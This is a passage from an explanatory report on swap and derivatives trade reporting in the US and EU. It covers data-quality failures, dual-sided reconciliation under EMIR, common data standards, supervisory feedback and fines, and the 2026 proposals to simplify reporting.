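Correcting only the units makes the answer worse. The program then adds 250, −400 and 150 and gets zero, so the dealers appear to offset one another. In fact, all three are on the same side, and if the market rate fell by one percentage point, they would together be $8 million a year worse off on these swaps. The program gets the correct total of $800 million only if someone also reverses Dealer B's sign.

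The rate names and dates already cause trouble when an analyst selects which swaps to add up. A search for "USD-LIBOR-BBA 3M" finds only Dealer A's swap. If the program reads dates in the American order, it treats that swap's end date, 03/04/2018, as 4 March, so a search for swaps that end in April 2018 misses it, and nothing in the record would look wrong to the analyst.

An analyst can work out three dealers' conventions in a few minutes. With 70 dealers, the analyst could have to learn 280 conventions for these four differences alone, and a real report has many more fields. Dealers might also change their systems without telling anyone. In the real data, Rogers said, firms might report a simple currency benchmark or credit index in seven or eight different ways.

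### Was O'Malia right?

O'Malia was a critic of the agency's leadership. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform "Basic" Analysis of Swap Data* called the commissioner an outspoken opponent of the agency's approach to swaps reform, and O'Malia's 2013 speech also attacked its rules on swap dealers and collateral. O'Malia also chaired the CFTC's technology advisory committee and was arguing for the agency to invest more in technology.

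The CFTC acknowledged in its 2020 proposal to rewrite the rules that the rules did not specify a standard set of data elements for describing a swap. The CFTC and SEC wrote in 2026 that repositories had once had some discretion over what swap data firms reported, and that this had led to a lack of standardisation. O'Malia emphasised the dealers' formats more than the repositories' discretion, but both problems follow from the 2012 decision to leave the format open.

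Some of the data was usable, so "not usable" was too strong a description of all of it. The CFTC could slowly produce market totals from it, and by 2016 Rogers said that staff used the data every day, including to assess particular firms' exposures. But progress was uneven. More than four years after reporting began, a managing director at a US dealer called the data on commodity swaps "completely unusable", according to DeFrancesco's *Beware the Commodity Swap Data Swamp*.

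### What the CFTC could have avoided

US regulators could not use the first swap data because the CFTC had not defined the fields properly, the checks on incoming reports were weak, and the agency had no system that could analyse the results. The CFTC could have prevented much, but not all, of these problems before the first report arrived.

The undefined fields were the most avoidable problem. Congress had told the CFTC to set consistent standards for data elements, and the energy firms had asked for a common format. A subcommittee of O'Malia's technology committee recommended ways to identify products and firms in March 2012, nine months before dealers began to report. The CFTC would also have discovered the problem if it had asked ten dealers to report the same sample swap, because it would have received ten different records.

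The CFTC had reason to be cautious, because some swaps are so unusual that no fixed list of fields can describe them fully. But it could have standardized how firms wrote dates, amounts and directions without deciding how to describe every custom contract. Experience was more useful for learning which fields firms would leave empty and which ones analysts would need. The CFTC began to fix the definitions in August 2013, when staff issued guidance on 30 data elements for credit default swaps.

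The CFTC could also have avoided the crashes by loading a large file of invented swaps before launch. Designing good analysis was harder. The agency's experience was in futures, where a few firms report highly standardised contracts, and it had never seen data on the whole swaps market. Staff could not know in advance every pattern they would want to look for. The agency was also short of money, and O'Malia had heard that it would never get the technology it needed. A common format would have helped here too, because the two economists would have had less data to clean by hand.

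The CFTC could have given repositories clear authority to reject a report with no notional amount, since it did not need experience to see that this would be useful. But automatic checks cannot catch every error. Collazo distinguished between complete, valid and accurate data. If a dealer types $250,000 instead of $250 million, the field is full and the number is in the right format, so the report is complete and valid but wrong. A repository that has seen thousands of similar swaps might query such a small amount, but it would have no grounds to query the report if the dealer had typed $240 million.

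To catch that error, someone has to compare the report with the other party's record of the trade. The CFTC required customers to point out any mistake they noticed in a dealer's report, but did not require them to look for mistakes. Most of the foreign regulators it consulted thought that both parties should report.

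## Why do two reports of the same trade disagree?

The EU required both parties to report every trade in order to catch reports that were complete and valid but wrong. EU lawmakers assumed that two firms would rarely make the same mistake independently, so most errors would show up as disagreements between the two reports.

In mid-2024, ten years after reporting began, about 30 percent of the open trades that both parties should have reported lacked a matched pair of reports. In some cases a firm had not reported. In others both had, but nothing in the records showed that the two reports described the same trade.

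### How repositories compare reports

Each derivative needs a unique transaction identifier (UTI), a code of up to 52 characters that both parties must put in their reports. A central counterparty normally creates the code for trades it clears, and a trading platform normally creates it for trades made there. Two banks that trade privately have to agree on which of them will create it. That bank must send it to the other in time for both to report by the end of the next business day.

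The repository then looks for the other party's report of each trade, a step called pairing. TRAction's *Pairing and matching under EMIR Refit* describes how one repository does this, by searching for a report with the same UTI and the same two counterparties. If the other party uses a different repository, the two repositories have to compare their records.

Once the repository has paired two reports, it compares them field by field, which is called matching. Some fields must be identical, while others have a tolerance, a margin within which two different values still count as agreeing. Tolerances suit numbers that two competent firms may calculate differently. Perrott's *When do validations kick in for certain EMIR Refit fields* gives the example of delta, which estimates how much an option's value changes when the price of the underlying asset moves.

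At the end of each day, the repository tells each party which of its trades have paired and matched. It does not decide who is right, so the parties have to contact each other, find the cause of any mismatch and send corrections.

For the first twelve years, repositories compared only some of the fields. The EU extended the comparison on 29 April 2026, a change that Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, had reminded firms about in *EMIR Reconciliation Reports* (2025). The change added 61 fields, including four on the daily value of the contract, according to KDPW's *EMIR Trade Repository development*. Of the new fields, 39 must match exactly, according to *EMIR Refit Phase 2 reconciliation* by SmartStream, which sells software for this work. Firms type the name of the underlying index as free text, and because that field is compared, "Euro Stoxx 50" and "EURO STOXX 50 Index" might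 not match. Two months after the change, ESMA was considering whether to drop that field, according to its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026).

### One swap, two reports

Take the swap between the regional bank and the dealer again, with invented details. The banks agreed it on Monday 2 June 2025 for €100 million and five years. A year later market rates have risen to 4 percent, and the banks have cut the notional amount to €80 million. The daily snapshot contains these two records:

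| | Regional bank's report | Dealer's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UTI (last five digits)** | 58812 | 58812 | Reports pair |
| **Direction** | Pays fixed | Receives fixed | Agree, because the two sides should be opposite |
| **Fixed rate** | 3 percent | 3 percent | Agree |
| **Notional amount** | €100,000,000 | €80,000,000 | Disagree |
| **End date** | 2 June 2030 | 3 June 2030 | Disagree |
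| **Current value** | +€3,630,000 | −€2,880,000 | Disagree |

These three disagreements have two causes. The regional bank did not record the cut to €80 million, so its notional amount and the value it calculated from that amount are both too high. The end dates differ because 2 June 2030 is a Sunday. The regional bank reported the date in the contract, and the dealer reported the next business day, when the last payment is due.

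The repository cannot determine from the two reports alone which one is right. The dealer might have reported a cut that never happened, so someone has to check the contract. Once the regional bank corrects the notional amount, its valuation falls to about €2,904,000, which is €24,000 more than the dealer's. The banks probably used slightly different market data, and a 1 percent tolerance would cover the difference.

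The problem is worse if the reports do not pair. Suppose the banks never cut the swap and both correctly report €100 million, but the dealer sends the UTI late and the regional bank makes up its own code to meet the deadline, so the snapshot holds two unpaired records. A supervisor who treats them as separate trades will count €200 million of swaps between the banks and think the dealer's failure would cost the regional bank about €7.3 million instead of €3.6 million.

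The supervisor could avoid double counting by using only the regional bank's reports, but would then miss any trade that the bank forgot to report. If the dealer has reported a €50 million swap that the regional bank missed, the true total is €150 million. Counting every record gives €250 million, and counting only the regional bank's gives €100 million. An analyst might guess that two €100 million records with the same parties, rate and dates describe one swap. That guess is fairly safe for a small bank, but two large dealers may make many nearly identical trades in a day.

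### How the comparison fails

Many firms rely on a few large ones, central counterparties and the clearing members that deal with them directly, for unique transaction identifiers (UTIs), valuations and collateral data. ESMA observed in its *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025) that these large firms often reported inconsistently. One mistake at a central counterparty can affect the reports of many customers.

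Two firms can also report the same trades differently because EU rules let firms report some contracts either individually or as a combined position. If a dealer reports 40 separate trades and its customer reports one position, none of the 41 records has a match, even if both firms have the right total. The parties are supposed to agree on a method beforehand.

When only one party reports that a trade has ended, the other party's record stays in the snapshot, and a supervisor who counts it sees an exposure that no longer exists. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) listed the failure to end trades properly among the problems that persisted.

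Sometimes a repository is at fault. WatersTechnology's *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game* described problems at repositories after the EU rewrote its rules in 2024, including some missing records. A supervisor looking for the other half of a trade cannot easily tell a lost report from one that nobody filed.

Two firms can value the same trade differently without either making a mistake, because many derivatives have no market price and each firm values them with its own model and data. These disagreements can be useful to supervisors, because they may mean that one party is asking for collateral the other does not think it owes. AIG and Goldman Sachs began arguing over the value of AIG's credit default swaps in the summer of 2007, more than a year before AIG's rescue. Supervisors would have seen the dispute if they had compared the two firms' valuations. EU firms have had to report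 valuations since 2014, but the rules did not require repositories to compare them until April 2026.

### What the figures show

ESMA has published a data quality report every year since 2021, but it has changed its measures, so no single series covers the whole period. In the first report, it wrote that the share of derivatives that reconciled had improved but was "still at an unsatisfactory level".

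ESMA later compared how many open trades each pair of firms reported having with each other. The discrepancy across the EU peaked at 26.1 percent in September 2021 and then gradually fell, according to ESMA's *2022 Report on Quality and Use of Transaction Data*. For positions, it fell from 27.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The test was lenient because if two firms each reported 100 trades with the other, the discrepancy was zero, even if no two reports described the same trade.

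One of the main goals of the 2024 rewrite, known as EMIR Refit, was to improve pairing and matching, partly through stricter rules on identifiers, according to DTCC's *EMIR Refit*. At first it seems to have made things worse. Industry insiders told Risk.net that more trades were failing to reconcile under the new rules (*Snap! Derivatives reports decouple after Emir Refit shake-up*). ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025) found slight improvements, but error rates were still well above the thresholds that ESMA and national supervisors had agreed.

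The rates then fell quickly in 2025. ESMA now uses five main indicators of missing and unpaired reports:

| Indicator | What it counts | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1A** | Open trades without a report from each side | About 30% | 10–12% |
| **1B** | Open positions without a report from each side | 55% | 10–12% |
| **1C** | Reports of new trades with no report from the other side | About 50% | Below 20% |
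| **1D** | Reports of new trades that a firm immediately combined into a position, with no report from the other side | About 45% | About 5% |
| **2A** | Open contracts that repositories mark as unpaired | About 30% | 10–12% |

All five cover only contracts that both parties had to report, so a trade with a firm outside the EU does not count as missing a second report. ESMA calculates 1A, 1B and 2A from the snapshot on the last working day of each month, and 1C and 1D from all the reports filed during the month.

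Of the five, 1C is probably the best measure of how well firms report today. The snapshot includes contracts that are years old, so 1A can improve simply because badly reported trades expire. But 1C may overstate the problem, because ESMA looks for the other report only within the same month. If one party reports on 31 March and the other on 1 April, the trade counts as missing a report even though both firms may have met the deadline.

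None of these indicators shows whether paired reports agree. In the first version of the example, 1A and 2A would count the swap as correctly reported, although the banks' notional amounts were €20 million apart. Among ESMA's indicators that do measure agreement, 2F divides the difference between two firms' total notional amounts by the total that one of them reported. If the banks had no other trades with each other, the error would be 20 percent for the regional bank and 25 percent for the dealer. Matching rates may also fall in 2026 just because repositories are comparing more fields.

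### Who has to correct the error

When two reports do not pair, ESMA often cannot tell which firm made the mistake, although it can tell which firm left out a missing valuation. ESMA wrote in its report for 2025 that it could not assign pairing errors to one party in advance, so supervisors may have to contact both. If the regional bank is in Portugal and the dealer is in France, each country's supervisor has to ask the firm in its own country. Both firms may reply that their reports are correct, and both may be right if a repository has lost a record.

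This also makes it harder to decide which firms to pursue. Under its agreement with national supervisors, ESMA passes on the details of firms that account for at least 1 percent of all incorrect reports in the EU. An unpaired report counts against the firm that filed it, whichever party caused the problem, so a careful firm that trades mostly with a careless dealer can get a bad score.

### Is the second report worth its cost?

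Dual-sided reporting exposes errors and, according to ESMA, helps supervisors trace risk through chains of intermediaries. It also provides a measure of data quality. The United States has no equivalent of the EU's 30 percent figure, but that does not mean US reports are more accurate.

The US relies on the reporting party to check its own work. Under rules the CFTC adopted in 2020, dealers must compare the repository's records of their open swaps with their own books at least every 30 days. This should catch swaps the repository has lost and closed swaps it still shows as open, but it will not catch a mistake that is also in the dealer's books.

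The second report catches errors only if someone else prepares it. In its report for 2022, ESMA described a Cypriot firm that fixed its reporting problem. The reports of a Dutch firm that used the same filing company also improved substantially, before the Dutch supervisor had contacted the firm. The two firms probably had the same problem because the same company filed for both. If one company files both sides of a trade, the two reports may agree and both be wrong. A second source for AI incident reports would also need to be independent of the first.

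Firms told ESMA that investigating and correcting mismatches between the two reports cost them more than filing the reports. They need special systems and staff, and must coordinate with every firm they trade with. For companies outside the financial sector that use derivatives to hedge, such as airlines or manufacturers, dual-sided reporting is the largest cost in the system. These companies make up about 55 percent of the firms that must report but account for less than 10 percent of reported trades.

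### ESMA's "report once" review

In June 2025 ESMA asked firms and authorities how to simplify financial reporting. Its call for evidence covered EMIR, MiFIR (which supervisors use mainly to detect market abuse) and SFTR (which covers securities lending and similar transactions). A firm may have to report the same derivative under both EMIR and MiFIR, in different formats and through different channels.

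In conclusions published on 2 July 2026, ESMA recommended merging the three regimes into one, under the principle of "report once". A firm would send its data once instead of separately under each set of rules. The principle does not mean that only one party would report each trade.

ESMA rejected a full move to single-sided reporting, arguing that authorities would lose the independent data they use to check whether reports are consistent and complete. Instead, it recommended that a bank or other financial firm report for both sides whenever it trades with a non-financial company, as already happens with smaller companies. The financial firm would be legally liable for the reports, and the company would have to supply any details the firm could not be expected to know. Repositories would no longer need to reconcile these trades.

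ESMA's objection to single-sided reporting applies to much of its own proposal. If a bank fills in both reports, supervisors still get information about the customer but lose the customer's independent account of the trade. ESMA acknowledged that firms' own controls would matter more. A separate EMIR rule would still require counterparties to compare their portfolios with each other to manage risk, which would provide another check.

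Still, giving up the second report here is sensible, because it would relieve more than half of reporting firms while keeping independent reports for most trades, at least for now. ESMA left open who should report when two financial firms trade with each other, and wants to settle that while designing the merged system.

ESMA lacked the data to estimate how much changing dual-sided reporting alone would save. It estimated that all three regimes together currently cost the industry between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year, and expected the merger to cut that by 22 to 24 percent, but these figures extrapolate from a survey of only 30 organisations. The supervisors that took part in the review spend about €19 million a year handling the data, so the industry spends at least fifty times as much producing it.

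The merger needs new legislation, and ESMA does not expect the new system before the second half of 2031. Wilkes (2026) reports in *Report once* that critics expect it to achieve little and say it will not fit with single-sided reporting. Many firms still want single-sided reporting and may get it despite ESMA's proposal, Wilkes (2026) reported in September in *Lifeline keeps Europe's hopes afloat for single-sided reporting*. If EU legislators agree to single-sided reporting, firms will no longer have to resolve mismatches between two reports, but supervisors will have no second report to reveal missing trades.

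## Did common standards, feedback and fines repair the data?

When two reports of a trade disagree, the firms know something is wrong, but they also need to know what a correct report looks like. Regulators spent more than a decade agreeing on common codes and definitions and rewriting their rules to use them. They also contacted the firms that made the most errors and fined a few.

EU data improved a great deal between the relaunch of reporting in April 2024 and the end of 2025, although about one open contract in ten still had no valuation. Common standards and direct feedback probably account for most of the improvement. There is little evidence that fines did. US data may have improved too, but the CFTC publishes no comparable error rates.

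### What each standard fixed

Four standards would now prevent most of the mistakes in the invented example, where three dealers each wrote amounts, directions, dates and rates in their own way.

The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or fund. Without it, one bank might appear in the data as "Northern Bank plc", "Northern Bk" and "NBK London", and a program would treat it as three firms. A public register links each code to the firm's official name and address, and since 2017 it has also recorded parent companies. Supervisors need to know the parent because a group like Lehman trades through many subsidiaries.

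The unique product identifier (UPI) is a code for a type of contract. It identifies the kind of swap, the currency and the market rate, so all three dealers' swaps would have had the same code, and one search would have found them. Terms that vary between contracts, such as the size and the end date, stay in separate fields.

The critical data elements are internationally agreed definitions of more than a hundred of those fields. Each definition sets out what the field means, how to write it and which values it accepts. Dealer B would report its swap as 400000000 with a currency code, rather than "-400", and state which party pays the fixed rate instead of using a minus sign. All three dealers would write the end date as 2018-04-03.

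XML labels data so that a computer can identify each item. The EU's XML format follows ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. It comes with a schema, a file that lists the permitted labels and formats. A repository's software checks each message against the schema and rejects the message if, for example, a mandatory field is missing.

| Standard | Agreed | First used in US reports | First used in EU reports |
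|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal entity identifier** | 2012 | 2012, as an interim code | 2014 |
| **Unique product identifier** | 2017 | January 2024 | April 2024 |
| **Critical data elements** | 2018 | 2022 | April 2024 |
| **One XML format for all firms** | 2022, in EU rules | Not yet required | April 2024 |

Firms could use the entity code within months after it was agreed, but they waited more than six years for the product code. The CFTC's first rules, in 2012, required firms to use a product code as soon as one existed. Regulators then had to agree on what counts as a single product, and the Financial Stability Board did not choose a company to issue the codes until 2019. US commodity swaps still have no product code.

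ESMA credits the XML format and the product code with making EU data easier to combine and compare, but neither shows whether a correctly formatted number is accurate.

The details behind a code can also change. Suppose a bank sells a subsidiary in 2027, and in 2028 an analyst looks up the subsidiary's trades from 2025. The register now shows the new parent, so the analyst may attribute the trades to a group that didn't own the subsidiary at the time. Morrow (2026), in *Comment on reference-data versioning and correction lineage*, asked US regulators to distinguish the stable code from the changing details behind it. An archive would then need to keep old versions of the register as well as old trades.

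### The US rewrite of 2020

Nearly ten years after Lehman failed, US supervisors still lacked a full view of what a large dealer's failure would cost its counterparties. A CFTC white paper (2018) described providing that view as perhaps the most pressing of the swaps reforms, and called the failure to complete it "certainly the most disappointing".

The CFTC adopted new reporting rules in September 2020, and firms began to follow them in 2022. The CFTC and SEC said one aim was to reduce the number of data elements. Repositories no longer have discretion over what firms report. A technical specification now defines each field, largely in line with the critical data elements, and all repositories apply the same checks. The CFTC also ended the daily snapshots that had filled the repositories with duplicates. Dealers now have until the end of the next business day to report, which gives them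 more time to check their work.

The rewrite added some fields as well, including a group on collateral. In December 2023 the CFTC proposed 49 more.

Three companies that run repositories told the CFTC and SEC in August 2026 that the current rules had "generally worked well". They have built their systems around these rules and want the SEC to adopt them too, which gives them a reason to praise the rules. Outsiders cannot check the companies' claim because error rates are not published.

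### The EU relaunch of 2024

The EU's rewrite, EMIR Refit, took effect on 29 April 2024. It introduced the product code and the XML format and raised the number of fields from 129 to 203. ESMA had given firms and repositories 18 months to prepare and published guidelines, validation rules and detailed schemas.

Even so, repositories rejected about 20 percent of records at the relaunch, according to ESMA, or nearly 25 percent, according to WatersTechnology. The rate then fell to between 1 and 2.5 percent, close to the average of 1.4 percent before the relaunch.

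The rewrite may still have improved the data. Repositories reject records that break the rules, and the new rules are stricter. If firms break them no more often than they broke the old ones, the accepted records should be better. The high rejection rate at launch was also partly a sign that the checks worked. In the United States in 2013, by contrast, repositories had accepted incomplete reports, and CFTC staff had to deal with them later. Still, ESMA expects the rejection rate to be close to zero, and at 2025 volumes even 1 percent would be about half a million records a day.

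Firms found the format much easier to get right than the content. Repositories rejected 0.23 percent of whole files at the launch and 0.0047 percent, or about one file in 21,000, by February 2025.

Old contracts were another problem. On the day of the launch, 12 million open derivatives, about 36 percent of the daily snapshot, lacked information that the new rules required. Firms had 180 days to report them again in the new format, but in February 2025, four months after the deadline, 2 percent were still in the old format. Many of these were cross-border trades, where several supervisors and firms had to act together.

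Some repositories were not ready either. They added several important functions only after the launch, including comparing reports across repositories and delivering data to the authorities. One repository caused most of the delivery problems. WatersTechnology reported calls for future launches to be staged. A staged launch would have helped here, because firms, repositories and authorities all had to switch systems on the same day, and an outsider could not easily tell whose system had failed.

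### Contracts without a current value

A supervisor who wants to spot danger needs valuations more than almost any other field. At the end of 2024, 12.6 percent of open derivatives in the EU had no valuation and 16.2 percent had an outdated one.

Outdated valuations fell from 25 percent in mid-2024 to below 5 percent by late 2025. Missing valuations rose sharply to a peak of more than 25 percent around the second quarter of 2025, then fell to about 10 percent by the end of the year. Markets fell sharply at the start of that quarter after the United States announced new tariffs, and supervisors lacked current values for about one contract in four when they most needed them.

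ESMA attributes the later improvement to firmer messages from supervisors and to automated checks at the repositories. It still considers too many valuations to be missing.

The remaining 10 percent could matter more than it seems to, because ESMA counts contracts rather than the money at risk in them. If a dealer has 1,000 open contracts and 100 lack a value, a supervisor can tolerate the gap as long as those 100 are small and ordinary. But firms may be most likely to leave out the values of unusual contracts that are hard to price, as AIG's credit default swaps were, and a dealer's largest hidden losses could be in those contracts.

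End dates improved more steadily. The share of open contracts with a missing or implausible end date (more than 51 years away) fell from about 11 percent in mid-2024 to about 2 percent at the end of 2025. A wrong end date can make a program count a contract that has expired or leave out one that is still open.

### Telling firms what they got wrong

ESMA and the national supervisors run a feedback programme alongside the automatic checks. When one of ESMA's data quality indicators exceeds an agreed threshold, usually 5 percent, national supervisors contact the firms responsible for a large share of the errors, ask for corrections and tell ESMA what they learned. Sometimes the indicator turns out to have raised a false alarm.

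In the round that began in late 2024, ESMA used 17 indicators, up from 11 the year before. It asked 18 national supervisors to contact 86 firms about 228 problems, not counting false alarms. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of the 228 cases (65 percent).

ESMA attributes the improvement largely to its own work and that of the national supervisors. That is plausible, because the firms received specific information about their own errors. But the figures do not prove it, because ESMA did not compare these firms with similar firms that nobody had contacted.

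Reporting was improving across the whole market at the same time. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the share of outdated valuations fell by more than two-thirds, and the share of trades without a report from each side fell by almost half. A contacted firm that halved its errors may have done no better than average. But the contacted firms made so many of the errors that their corrections probably explain much of the market's improvement.

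The timing also makes the programme look more effective than it was. ESMA chose the firms for their errors in the first eight months after the relaunch, when many were still fixing new systems. Some would have improved without contact from their supervisor. ESMA could better estimate the programme's effect by comparing firms just above its threshold for contact with firms just below it, since the two groups should be otherwise similar.

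Still, the programme takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if it caused only some of the improvement. Supervisors contacted fewer than one in 2,000 of the EU's reporting counterparties. ESMA also met regularly with BaFin, the German financial supervisor, to discuss errors by German firms and decide which to fix first. ESMA reported several important benefits for the data and said it was open to repeating the arrangement.

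### Have fines helped?

Regulators have imposed some large penalties for misreporting, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises reporting. These are among the best known:

| Year | Regulator | Firm | Penalty | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2015** | CFTC | Deutsche Bank | $2.5 million | Poor reporting of cancelled swaps and slow corrections |
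| **2016** | ESMA | DTCC's European repository | €64,000 | Regulators had to wait too long for data |
| **2017** | CFTC | Citibank and an affiliate | $550,000 | Wrong entity identifiers |
| **2017** | FCA | Merrill Lynch International | £34.5 million | 68.5 million derivative trades not reported |
| **2020** | CFTC | Deutsche Bank | $9 million | A reporting outage in 2016 and the errors that followed |
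| **2021** | ESMA | UnaVista, a repository | €238,500 | Unreliable data and poor access for regulators |
| **2023** | CFTC | Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America | More than $50 million in total | Swap reporting failures, among other violations |

ESMA can fine repositories, but only national supervisors can fine the firms that report to the repositories, and they rarely do. ESMA reports that 11 national supervisors took 158 enforcement actions over data quality in three reporting regimes from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 144 concerned MiFIR, the market-abuse regime, 14 concerned derivatives reporting under EMIR, and none concerned securities lending. ESMA found no clear relationship between how much a country enforced the rules and how large its market was.

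In 2023 EU supervisors imposed seven sanctions for EMIR reporting failures, with fines totalling €342,705. In 2024 they imposed two, one in Finland and one in Germany. One was a fine of €90,000, or about 50 cents for each reporting counterparty in the EU, and the other carried no fine.

Most of ESMA's error rates still fell in 2025, so supervisors did not need many fines to get better data. But the threat of a fine may have mattered. A firm might ignore its supervisor's message about 50,000 missing valuations if it did not know that the supervisor could punish it.

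Deutsche Bank and Merrill Lynch International both had further reporting failures after being fined. The CFTC's 2015 order required Deutsche Bank to pay a penalty and improve its reporting, but in April 2016 the bank's reporting system failed for several days, and its attempts to fix the problem caused new errors. The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, fined Merrill Lynch International in 2006 for faulty reports of securities trades, and the FCA fined it again in April 2015 for the same kind of failure. The firm's failure to report derivatives began in February 2014 and lasted until February 2016, more than nine months after the second fine.

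These cases do not prove that fines are useless, because regulators tend to fine the firms with the worst systems, and those firms are the most likely to fail again. A fine might also change the behaviour of other firms more than that of the firm that pays it. The large CFTC penalties of 2023 would be a good test, but the United States has no public measure of data quality to show whether the data improved afterwards.

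Fines are more clearly useful against a firm that hides errors or refuses to correct them. For honest mistakes, a list of the faulty records is more useful because the firm can act on it immediately. Fines can also discourage firms from looking for their own errors, so regulators should be more lenient with firms that report the errors they find.

### Which old errors are worth correcting?

CFTC rules require firms to correct every error they discover, even in a swap that ended years ago. The CFTC granted a partial exemption in response to a September 2025 request from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, according to Godsell's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief for Swap Data Reporting Error Corrections*. ISDA argued that correcting all past errors often cost more than it was worth.

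CFTC staff agreed in December. They said they would not recommend enforcement against firms that left certain old errors uncorrected. Norton Rose Fulbright's *CFTC issues no-action relief for swap data error correction* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- **Ended swaps:** A firm can leave most errors alone if the swap ended before the latest change to the reporting rules took effect, or more than two years before the firm discovered the error. It must still correct the most important fields, such as the codes for the parties and the transaction.
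- **Open swaps:** A firm has to correct only the most recent data it reported for the swap, not every earlier version.

The relief binds only the CFTC division that issued it, which can withdraw it.

CFTC staff had already relaxed a related rule in July 2025. A firm no longer has to notify the CFTC of an error that affects at most 5 percent of its open swaps in the same asset class, according to Steptoe's *CFTC's DMO Issues No-Action Letter Providing Relief from Swap Data Error Correction*. A dealer with 100,000 open interest rate swaps could have errors in 5,000 of them without sending a notice. The threshold is based on the number of swaps, so an error in a $10 billion swap counts the same as one in a $10 million swap. A threshold based on dollar amounts would fit the purpose of the data better.

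The December relief makes sense for a supervisor who wants to know which firms are in danger now. A swap that has ended cannot cause further losses, and a firm could use the time it spends on its old records to work on missing valuations.

Investigators and researchers lose more, because a firm can now leave a swap's earlier values wrong even while the swap is open. Someone who wanted to know how a position like the London Whale's had grown would need the value of each swap on each day. An investigator can demand the firm's books, and should at least be able to work out which firm to ask, because the CFTC kept the duty to correct identifiers. A researcher studying the whole market usually cannot get those books. Most of the errors in the first decade of US data will probably never be corrected.

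### Has the form become too long?

In June 2026 the CFTC and SEC asked the public how to simplify swap reporting. They acknowledged that the complexity of their own rules may have contributed "unintentionally, yet significantly" to inaccurate, incomplete or late data. As an example, they gave the CFTC's requirement of up to 128 data elements, which firms have to gather from many separate systems. The agencies said this had led to large numbers of potentially inconsistent reports. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in a press release that poorly calibrated data collection "can hinder, rather than enhance, understanding and accountability" (SEC, 2026).

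The industry agreed. ISDA and SIFMA's *Comments on Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data* (2026) proposes removing 43 of the 128 fields, about a third. SIFMA represents banks, brokers and asset managers, and ISDA's chief executive is now Scott O'Malia, the former CFTC commissioner who had criticised the early swap data. SIFMA's asset management group (SIFMA AMG, 2026) also told the agencies that complexity contributes to inaccurate reporting.

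A longer form gives firms more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every field applies to a swap and a firm gets each one wrong once in a thousand times, independently of the others. With 128 fields, about 12 percent of its reports will contain at least one error. With 85 fields, about 8 percent will. But the firm would be no more accurate on the 85 fields that remain, so data quality would look better without any improvement in the valuations or notional amounts that supervisors use. Cutting fields improves those only if firms use the time they save to get the rest right.

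The EU's experience also suggests that the number of fields is not the main problem. EMIR Refit added more than 70 fields, and error rates fell over the next 20 months, though part of that fall was recovery from a difficult launch. This suggests that firms can cope with a long form if the fields are clearly defined and someone tells them about their mistakes.

The strongest example in the industry's letter is collateral. The CFTC requires 15 fields on collateral and margin for each trade, about 12 percent of the total, but firms do not manage collateral trade by trade. Suppose a fund has three swaps with a dealer, worth $5 million, −$3 million and $1 million to the fund. The dealer owes the fund $3 million overall, so it hands over $3 million in collateral for the whole portfolio. If the report on each swap then shows $3 million, adding the reports together gives $9 million of collateral.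 The CFTC's fields include a portfolio code that lets a careful analyst count the collateral only once, but the firm still has to send the same information three times.

ISDA and SIFMA conclude that these fields do not produce meaningful results. Moving most of the information would be better than deleting it. EU firms already report margin separately from trades. Supervisors need to know about collateral, because demands for it can ruin a firm that has not yet lost money on its contracts. AIG needed a rescue in 2008 largely because it could not meet such demands.

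The letter's case for deletion is stronger for swaps that the parties intend to clear immediately. After clearing, the data sometimes still show the original swap as open, alongside the two that replaced it. ISDA and SIFMA want to end the reports of the original swap that go to repositories for regulators' use, and to rely on the central counterparty's reports of the two new swaps. That would remove the false exposures, but the agencies should first check that investigators could still find out who had traded with whom.

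Another proposal, from ISDA and SIFMA, would go too far by removing fields that ask for information firms do not already have or collect. This would save money, but supervisors sometimes need information that firms have no reason of their own to gather. In 2008 many firms did not know how exposed they were to Lehman across all their subsidiaries, and a rule that limited reports to what firms already recorded would have left that gap.

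The associations also want the agencies to test reporting rules written as computer code, using a system ISDA has developed. Firms that ran the same code would interpret the rules the same way, which should prevent many of the differences the CFTC encountered in 2013. But a mistake in the code would appear in every report produced with it, including both reports of the same trade.

ISDA and SIFMA say they want lower compliance costs, and almost every change they propose would save their members money. They could still be right about collateral, but the agencies should not rely on them to decide which fields supervisors need. The agencies could check which fields their own analysts have used in the past few years and which fields firms leave empty. They have asked the public about the empty fields.

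Others have long suspected that simplification would be used to weaken the rules. Better Markets, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raised this concern in its *Review of the Swap Data Reporting Rules* (2017) about the review that led to the 2020 rewrite. It also replied to the 2026 request, according to the CFTC and SEC's list of comments. XBRL International's *SEC and CFTC ask* (2026) emphasized common identifiers and shared definitions more than the amount of data. XBRL International promotes its own standard for business reports, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

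A request for comment does not change any rules, so the agencies would still have to propose specific changes and ask for comments again. The repositories want about 18 months to prepare once the technical details are final. The SEC currently lets firms report swaps on individual securities largely according to the CFTC's rules, but that permission expires in November 2029. If the SEC has not changed its own rules or extended the permission by then, firms will have to report under two different sets of requirements.

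## What have supervisors been able to learn from the data?

Supervisors in Europe now use derivatives reports every day and can answer questions that nobody could have answered in 2008. They have been much less successful at spotting dangers they did not know to look for. When the US investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021, EU repositories held clear signs of its growing bets, but ESMA did not publish an analysis of them until fourteen months later. Supervisors may have caught other problems early and dealt with them privately, so the public record probably understates what they have found.

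### The energy crisis, day by day

During the energy crisis of 2022–2023, national supervisors checked EMIR data almost every day to follow the derivatives markets and prepare possible policy responses, according to ESMA. Their main worry was that energy companies would run short of cash. Suppose a power company has agreed to sell 1 million megawatt-hours next year at €100 each, and the market price then rises to €300. The company can still deliver the power and earn what it planned, but the contract is now worth €200 million less to it, and it may have to post that much collateral within a day or two. Some European utilities needed emergency credit from their governments for this reason.

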